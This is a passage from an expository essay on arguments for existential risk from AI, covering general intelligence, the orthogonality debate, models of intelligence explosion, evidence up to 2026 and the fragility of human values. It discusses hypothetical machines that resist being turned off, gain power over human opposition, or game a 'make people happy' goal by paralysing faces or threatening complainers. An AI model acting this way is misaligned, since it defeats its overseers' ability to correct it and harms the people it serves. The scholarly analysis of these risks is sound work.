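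Hanson's view weakens P1 less than it seems to, because machines could still overtake people at one skill after another until few skills remained, even if intelligence is just an average over many skills. Hanson accepts that superintelligence is plausible, which surprised the economist Bryan Caplan, who rejects the idea in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. Hanson disputes a particular story about P2, the premise of rapid improvement. He describes it in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this story, a small team finds one big innovation in the design of its AI system, and the system then improves very quickly. A single innovation could do that if there were one general ability to improve, but it is much less likely to if there are thousands of separate skills.

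Psychologists had a similar dispute about human intelligence. According to New Scientist (2011), Charles Spearman held that one general factor, g, lies behind performance on all mental tests, while Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities. Each eventually conceded part of the other's case, and in 1993 John B. Carroll's huge reanalysis of the data placed a single general factor above many narrower abilities. This doesn't refute Hanson, because the general factor describes how people differ from one another. Abilities can be separate even if people who are strong in one tend to be strong in others, just as arms and legs are separate even though people with long arms tend to have long legs.

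*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, observed that researchers had expected general intelligence since 1956 but had kept getting narrow successes. Programs had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and self-driving cars could navigate traffic but do little else. The post concluded that people should lower their estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. By the same reasoning, they should now raise it, because a single language model can translate a poem, draft a contract and find the bug in a program.

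However, these systems are much better at some kinds of task than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising errors that few people would make. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, since a good score shows only skill at that sort of puzzle. They also doubt that any single number could rank such a system against a person, because the ranking would depend on which kinds of task were included and how much each counted, and equally reasonable choices would give different rankings.

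The prediction that computers would stay narrow has failed, but Hanson's doubt about a single underlying quantity still looks reasonable. The early writers often described "human level" as a point that a machine passes as it improves, but an uneven system may have no such point. It could be far better than any person at breaking into computers and still fail at something a child finds easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that such failures, on their own, don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The argument about survival depends on whether the system is good enough at the skills needed for power.

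### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon believe that the case for existential risk from AI equivocates on the word "intelligence". They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when each is read charitably, but they hold that these readings use different notions of intelligence, so the conclusion does not follow.

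Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligence means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal that somebody else has set. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The argument can be repaired only if a single meaning makes both premises true, so they try each meaning in turn.

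If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find it hard to believe that a machine that greatly exceeded human thinking could have just any goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, for moral reasons among others. Someone raised to value only paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to live, and such a machine should be able to do the same.

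Both could instead be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it endangers nobody because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the chance that its opponent would take a bribe. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that can widen its view like the general has more than instrumental intelligence, and they see no principled reason why it would stop short of considering its own goals.

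Müller and Cannon imagine a system called AlphaGo+++ and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Defenders of the argument expect it to have the first four, which include "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and the idea of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning. They apparently expect it never to reach the other ten, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this division arbitrary.

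Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect about. They object that the argument's defenders have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is that a machine might see what is right and not be moved to do it. They grant that this is possible but say that it needs its own argument, and that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that they may be mistaken, and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

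### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and thought it might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard for judging the alternatives, and the standard it has is its present goal. If a machine built to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the goal it has.

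Häggström described one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine. The captor promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses. The machine gives up its goal because doing so results in more paperclips. Even here it reasons only about means, and Häggström said he would be hard-pressed to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

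On the fourteen thoughts, he pointed out that "accessible" can mean either that a machine can consider a thought or that it will conclude the thought is true. A superintelligent machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad. Its conclusion depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and an intelligent system avoids false beliefs. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the machine may well agree and carry on anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

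Häggström wrote that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions hold but could not rule it out. Even if they do hold, human beings would not necessarily be safe. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace them with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström also admitted that his defence was slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

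### Whether the charge succeeds

The charge of equivocation fails because it treats the range of a machine's reasoning and the choice of its goals as one ability. When the imaginary Go machine thinks of bribery, it has found a new means to the goal it already had, just as the general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war. A machine can therefore have instrumental intelligence that covers every field, which is all the premise about superintelligence requires. AlphaGo is harmless because it can reason only about the Go board, and a machine without that limit could still have the same goal.

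Müller and Cannon's evidence also falls short of refuting the orthogonality thesis, which says that great intelligence *can* go with a terrible goal. They would have to show that reflection always removes terrible goals, but their evidence is that people sometimes reflect and sometimes change. In an online discussion with the authors, one reader observed that people have general intelligence and still devote their lives to anything from proving Fermat's last theorem to exterminating other races. Another reader, who believed in objective moral truth, accepted that a machine could learn that making paperclips is wrong and asked why that would change its behaviour. Müller and Cannon treat the possibility that it wouldn't as a separate assumption, but it is better understood as one way for the orthogonality thesis to be true, because the machine has learned more and kept its goal.

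One reader offered a counterexample based on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which gets the highest possible score on the measure he devised with Legg. AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives and never questions it. Another commenter replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon had already noted that it cannot revise them. AIXI therefore doesn't show that a system able to reason about its goals would keep them. The first reader granted that AIXI would need too much computation to exist in this universe, so it is poor evidence about machines that engineers could build.

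The objection has more force against Häggström's account of how goals stay fixed. His machine judges every alternative by a single settled goal. People have no such goal, and a trained network with a loose collection of habits may not have one either. A system with conflicting motives might change its aims when it thought about them, as people do. But Müller and Cannon give no reason to expect the new aims to be better. Two nationalists from rival countries could reflect for years and still be on opposite sides. If a machine's goals could shift, its makers would find its behaviour harder to predict, even if they had carefully checked its original goals.

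## Whether machine intelligence would improve itself quickly

Good expected an intelligence explosion because machines would design better machines. But a machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better and take ten years to do so. P2, the premise that a human-level machine would quickly improve until it was far beyond human level, therefore depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each round takes. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each tried to describe this dependence more precisely.

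### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers set out the argument in three steps: building human-level AI, going from there to AI+ (more intelligent than anyone), and going from AI+ to AI++, or superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, although he thought years would not be an unreasonable guess for those.

Whether human-level AI leads to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how people build the human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving wouldn't make their children more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a person is no more intelligent than the person. Chalmers classed machine learning as extendible, meaning that improving the method can produce more intelligent systems. Developers use machine learning to build today's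 leading systems, so the inference from AI to AI+ looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the newest machine is a hundred times as intelligent as the original makers, which Chalmers gave as an example of superintelligence. The chain relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original makers.

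Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought they differed fairly little in their ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of P2, Thorstad (2024) objected that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also pointed out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound. The Turing example shows that a good designer can achieve a great deal in a new field, but the thesis has to hold over dozens of generations.

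Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Bales and colleagues added that the effect could be slow and indirect, for example if a cleverer system gave human engineers ideas for a different system. They also raised the more basic difficulty that "ten per cent more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence has a scale on which multiplication is meaningful, as length does. If we can only rank minds from lower to higher, the thesis is meaningless.

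Chalmers gave a partial answer that avoids the word "intelligence". If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, then programming ability would explode, along with any ability that tends to rise with it. This version of the argument fits today's systems, which are better at some tasks than others, but it leaves uncertain which abilities would rise with programming. Skill at science might, while wisdom and the ability to wage war might not.

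David Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles limit the growth itself. Much higher intelligence may not be possible, people may be unable to take the first step, or the gains may shrink. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows rapidly has little connection with abilities that matter. The third group, defeaters, includes circumstances, such as an energy shortage, and motives, since people might ban the research or an AI smarter than humans might choose not to build a successor.

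Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle. An AI+ would have a good reason to hesitate before building a machine smarter than itself, because it might be unable to control that machine's goals. Bales and colleagues credit this argument to the legal scholar Peter Salib. Chalmers was less sure that people would hold back. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

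### The multiplication factor k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next round per neutron in the current one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

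On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks until k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, reached 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons takes more than 1,100 rounds of fission to double. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. By then it had doubled 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold.

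The reaction in the pile grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of the fragments rather than from the split itself. Without these delayed neutrons k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they appeared. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to push the rod back in. In a nuclear explosion k might be around 2.3.

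Two piles with the same k can therefore grow at very different speeds, depending on how long a round takes. The same would be true of machines that improve machines. A round of improvement takes years if it requires a new chip factory, but might take days if it only requires rewriting a program. Yudkowsky called an AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains on such short timescales.

He set out three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is far below 1 because each further gain in performance needs exponentially more work, and life would continue much as before. If a million units of work yield a gain of 6 (the logarithm of a million), adding those 6 units to the work raises the gain to only about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would do less interesting work than he did, because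 earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky modeled this scenario on the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. In this scenario, no single AI would matter much beside billions of people. Machines would take over more and more of the work, and the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

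In an "intelligence explosion", each improvement an AI makes to itself quickly leads, on average, to well over one further improvement. Yudkowsky argued that large gains in intelligence don't seem to become exponentially harder, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. He also observed that people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms.

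That contrast is a good reason to expect machines to gain more from reinvestment than people have, but it doesn't show how much more. The evidence from evolution is weaker. Yudkowsky called his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified", and the time natural selection took is a poor guide to how long engineers would need. He also said he meant the nuclear pile as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. He noted that the comparison differs in one way that favours an intelligence explosion, because uranium, unlike an intelligent machine, doesn't look for a way round the control rod.

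### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction:

dI/dt = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom expected a "crossover", after which most of the effort would come from the system itself. From then on, a more intelligent system would also be better at designing improvements to itself.

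Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so that optimization power equals I. If human level is set at 1, time is measured in years, and recalcitrance also starts at 1, the system's intelligence initially rises at one unit a year. The table gives three possible paths for recalcitrance after that.

| | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
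|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | dI/dt = I ÷ I = 1 | dI/dt = I | dI/dt = I × I = I² |
| Solution | I = 1 + t (linear) | I = eᵗ (exponential) | I = 1 ÷ (1 − t) (infinite at one year) |
| Level after 1 month | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Level after 6 months | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Level after 11 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 999 years | 6.9 years | Just under 1 year |

After a month the three systems are within 1 per cent of one another, too close for an engineer to tell apart. But a thousandfold increase takes one of them a year and another a millennium. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last column means only that growth would continue until something outside the equation stopped it.

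The columns are less distinct than their names suggest. If recalcitrance rose gradually and had only doubled by the time intelligence reached 1,000, reaching that level would take about ten years. If recalcitrance had halved by then, it would take about five. A system that started at a tenth of the assumed rate would take ten times as long in every column. Both the starting rate and how recalcitrance would change are unknown, and Bostrom treated the equation as an aid to thought, not a way to calculate a date.

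Bostrom concluded that a fast or medium takeoff looks likely, though a slow one "cannot be excluded", according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on his chapter. By "fast" he meant minutes, hours or days, and by "medium" months or years. One reason he gave was that a new human-level machine might be easy to improve. For example, it could read the whole Library of Congress, or its owners could buy it far more hardware.

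A member of the reading group asked why these improvements would still be available when a machine reached human level. A machine that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet by then, and developers who could gain from more hardware would already have bought it. The development of language models has since supported this objection. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and run them on very large numbers of chips from the start, so much of the possible improvement from these sources has already been used.

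Bostrom also argued that recalcitrance might fall as 1/I, as in the last column. He supposed that a system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computers, while human effort stays constant. Constant effort can produce this exponential growth only if each further unit of capability takes less effort than the last. If the machine then adds its own effort, equal to the human effort at first and rising with its intelligence, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

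Thorstad replied that the effort was not constant. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the research effort required for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising and that Bostrom's model would therefore not predict even exponential growth.

Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion also depends on how we measure intelligence. Over those 43 years, the effort grew eighteenfold, while the number of transistors that engineers added each year grew about three-million-fold. If we measure intelligence in transistors, the effort per unit of added intelligence therefore fell enormously, as Bostrom's argument requires. Recalcitrance rose only if intelligence rises by the same amount each time the number of transistors doubles.

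Thorstad believes something close to this. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. He also finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as they would have if intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors. But much of his evidence is ambiguous. Chess ratings use a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had pointed out in 2010 that a thesis about proportionate growth can be true on one scale and false on another.

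### Diminishing returns and the measure r

Thorstad argues more broadly that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because they would have the same hard discoveries left to make.

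Thorstad also warns against assuming that steep growth will continue. A well-known 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. He argues that the claim that growth will be sustained over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

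That standard is fair for the version of P2 in which intelligence grows towards infinity, but P2 itself requires growth to last only until a machine is far above human level. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes a "hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. How far above human level a machine must be to endanger people is a separate question, covered by P5, the premise that a machine could overcome human opposition.

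Even over a long period of improvement, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow progress only if it outpaced growth in the number and quality of researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, turned this comparison into something researchers can try to measure. They imagined AI systems that do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next system. They argued that better software could make existing chips far more productive, in reply to the objection that machines could not build better chips fast enough.

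The number that matters in such a loop is the returns to software research, usually written r. It is the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a year:

- With r at 2, the next doubling takes eight and a half months. Ten doublings, which make a thousandfold gain, take 3.3 years.
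- With r at 1, every doubling takes a year, and ten take ten years.
- With r at 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. Ten take about a thousand years.

The threshold at r = 1 works much like the threshold at k = 1 in Yudkowsky's pile, but r and k measure different things. A pile whose k stays a little above 1 grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, whereas when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

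Thorstad's own example shows why diminishing returns don't settle whether AI would improve itself quickly. Research effort rose eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Chip research became much harder, but if chips had been able to do the research, it would still have been far above the threshold. Drug discovery, where results per dollar fell more than fortyfold, looks much less favourable. P2 depends on which of these two fields AI software resembles.

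Eth and Davidson cautiously argued that the limited data on past improvements in algorithms suggest the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. The sequel by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models further limits, including how far software can improve and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. This loss matters because the loop might supply more researchers without supplying better ones, and a thousand copies of one scientist may all have the same idea.

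*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues from 2024, so the sequel does not independently confirm r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews this debate and finds weak data and badly specified models. It calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain and recommends targeted experiments. A commenter replied that researchers would learn more by studying what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. Both suggestions seem sensible, since r describes research that machines would do, while the past data come from research done by people.

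### Data, chips and experiments

Research also needs things other than thought, and Thorstad points out that the parts of a process that can't go faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If a machine does nine-tenths of the work instantly and the other tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster, however clever the machine is. Mines, power stations and chip factories could plausibly be the slow part.

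Benthall looked for such limits in one skill, prediction, which he took to be part of any improvement in intelligence. A predictor starts with expectations and updates them by a rule of probability as it receives data. It could improve in four ways. It could calculate the update more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It could start with better expectations, but it has no intelligent way to choose these without data. Or it could obtain more informative data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concluded that a machine can't improve far by changing itself alone, and that policy should focus on who holds data and hardware.

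Benthall showed that perfect calculation is a limit, but it would constrain only systems close to it, and he gave no evidence that real ones are. He was also too quick to rule out improvement through better starting expectations. A trained network's starting expectations come partly from its design and learning method, and researchers improve both by trying alternatives. People learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, so it must be possible to learn much more from the same data. Benthall's point about dependence on the outside world is stronger, but it rules out only a machine that improves in isolation, and Yudkowsky's machine buys or steals computing time.

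Benthall also calculated that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, Bostrom's equation gives the linear growth shown in the table above. His claim that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance is too harsh, because Thorstad reports that Bostrom expected improvements to copied brains to run into diminishing returns before long.

The most likely bottlenecks in AI research are training and experiments. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months and that testing a new algorithm often takes a great deal of expensive computing. A million artificial researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. But Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each round could be shorter than the last. That would require the efficiency gains to continue,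 and it would not happen if researchers keep using them to run larger experiments that take just as long.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled the time spent waiting for test results. The simulation defines intelligence as the chance of picking the best available idea to test rather than a random one. Each test takes the same time regardless of which agent chose it. An agent that picks well 90 per cent of the time is therefore at most nine times as fast as one that picks well 10 per cent of the time, and it comes close to that only when nearly all the ideas are bad. If every idea is good, the two are equally fast. Even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

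The simulation shows how waiting limits progress, but the ninefold ceiling comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If human researchers picked the best idea one time in a thousand, the ceiling would be about a thousandfold. In the model, a clever agent also cannot invent a quicker test or work out the answer without one. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research lies between his two cases, since its experiments run on computers but can occupy them for weeks.

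Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: it can improve software, improve chip technology, or help to produce more chips. The software loop can run faster than the others because it needs no new factories. If its returns are too low, the other two could still speed up progress, but over years, because people have to design, build and equip the plants. Which loop dominates affects the danger, because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct bad goals.

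### The evidence up to late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent systems by up to a fifth.

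A feedback loop with r above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but so would rising investment, and developers spent far more on chips and staff over those years. Inferring a loop from the trend alone would repeat Bostrom's mistake about Moore's law, which was to treat the effort as constant. The measure is also reaching its limit. By May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. A horizon is also not a scale of intelligence, since a task that takes twice as long need not be twice as hard.

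Evidence about AI doing AI research is more direct. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the figure, so it needs outside confirmation. The company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

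Thorstad's rule about bottlenecks reconciles these two findings. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, machines would have to do half the work instantly. The finding is therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way at Anthropic by September 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen if machines did nearly everything. Under the same rule, increasing the machines' share from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the speed from 10 to 100 times the old pace, provided that chips and experiments did not hold up the remaining work.

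## Why the goals of a capable system might not match human interests

A machine that made itself a thousand times more capable would be good news if its goals matched people's. P3 is the premise that they won't match unless researchers first solve a hard technical problem. To support P3, the early writers first made a claim about which minds are possible, then used claims about human values to show that a bad goal is likely as well as possible.

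### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He treated intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent, so an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however clever or stupid it was. A superintelligence's final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

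Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But a system with an irrational goal could still be intelligent, because by "intelligence" he meant only skill at achieving goals. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom took no side, because the man could be a superb planner either way.

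Bostrom had also answered the objection, familiar from the dispute with Müller and Cannon, that moral truths would change a very intelligent machine's goals. The philosopher David Hume held that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. But the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths.

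In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and he accepted that such a machine could be intelligent by that definition. He still felt that its goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel gave no argument for a standard that every mind must share, so his objection does not refute the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

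The orthogonality thesis is still accepted partly because it is such a modest claim. Bostrom stated in a note that it concerns what is logically possible, and that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. Under the thesis, a machine that loves people is as possible as one that loves paperclips. If the thesis is right, enough intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but we can't infer from it which goals real machines will have.

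Goertzel's objection that a disaster can be possible without being likely therefore applies here. He repeated it in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky accepted the principle, writing in a comment on a post by Bryan Caplan at Econlib (2016) that "'possibility' doesn't mean anything and only probabilities matter".

### Complex values, fragile values and the random draw

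Bostrom took a first step towards showing that mismatched goals are probable when he wrote that an AI with a goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Human values take much longer to describe. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which Legg and Hutter also used to weight environments. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

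In MIRI's 2013 list of theses, Yudkowsky claimed that human preferences would still be highly complex even if people had thought everything through. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found, supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A programmer would struggle to fit it into a page of code, because each item needs a further definition to separate the valuable kind from the worthless kind, such as friendship from flattery. The article concedes that nobody can prove the claim without first settling what makes anything valuable.

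Suppose a machine's goal came from a string of random binary digits. A goal that takes 10 digits to specify would turn up about once in a thousand draws, and one that takes 100 digits about once in 10³⁰. Human values presumably need far more than 100 digits. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a randomly generated goal would do nothing people regard as worthwhile, since it would be very unlikely to produce by accident a diverse civilisation of conscious beings with interesting lives.

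Yudkowsky's fragility thesis holds that goals that nearly match human interests are not good enough. He compared a goal system to his ten-digit telephone number. A number with one wrong digit is 90 per cent right, but dialling it does not reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar to him.

Yudkowsky's main example in *Value is Fragile* (2009) is boredom. An alien species might share almost all human values but mind repetition much less. It could spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience for ever, with slightly different pixel colours each time. He also described two other minds. One wants the feelings that come with discovery and friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends. The other makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

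In these examples, the value of a future is something like a product of separate goods, so if one is zero, the whole value is zero. If the value were a sum of ten equal goods, losing one would reduce it by only a tenth. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one human value works like a factor in a product, but not that all of them do.

Some readers replied that any intelligent mind would get bored, because a mind that never tried anything new would fail. Yudkowsky answered that most goal-seeking machines would explore for as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds should do the same, trying several and then staying with whichever pays best. Bored humans, however, want novelty for its own sake.

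In the 2010 essay that IEET carried, Goertzel doubted that human value is fragile. He called it "fairly robust" and argued that it has changed over the centuries, already takes many forms and will change again alongside AI. The past changes were real but small. Bostrom observed that the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, yet their brains were nearly identical. Every human culture has consisted of people who become bored, feel pain and form attachments. They also judged each change in values as it came, and could resist the ones they hated. Neither Goertzel's evidence nor Yudkowsky's thought experiments show what would happen if one of these shared traits disappeared.

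The fragility thesis also depends partly on P5, the premise that a machine could overcome all opposition. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, agreed that an imprecise goal would produce a dull universe if something pursued it relentlessly. But the commenter thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. If there were many agents with different goals, whatever one agent's goal left out would not determine the whole future.

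Another commenter there raised the more serious objection that the random draw has no definite meaning until someone specifies the possible goals and the chance of each. The claim that most possible goals are bad is about a made-up list, and we can use it to forecast the goals of real machines only if they get those goals in a way that resembles drawing from that list.

### "Make people happy"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a stated goal that goes wrong is "make people happy". A machine needs some way to measure happiness, and each measure is highest in a situation nobody wants. If the machine counts smiles, it can paralyse faces into a grin. If it counts what people report, it can threaten anyone who complains. If it measures activity in the brain's pleasure centres, it can stimulate them directly, as MIRI predicted and as the AI in Bostrom's story planned to do to its sponsor. A kind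 person would reject all of these because they sacrifice other things that people value, but the stated goal doesn't mention those things.

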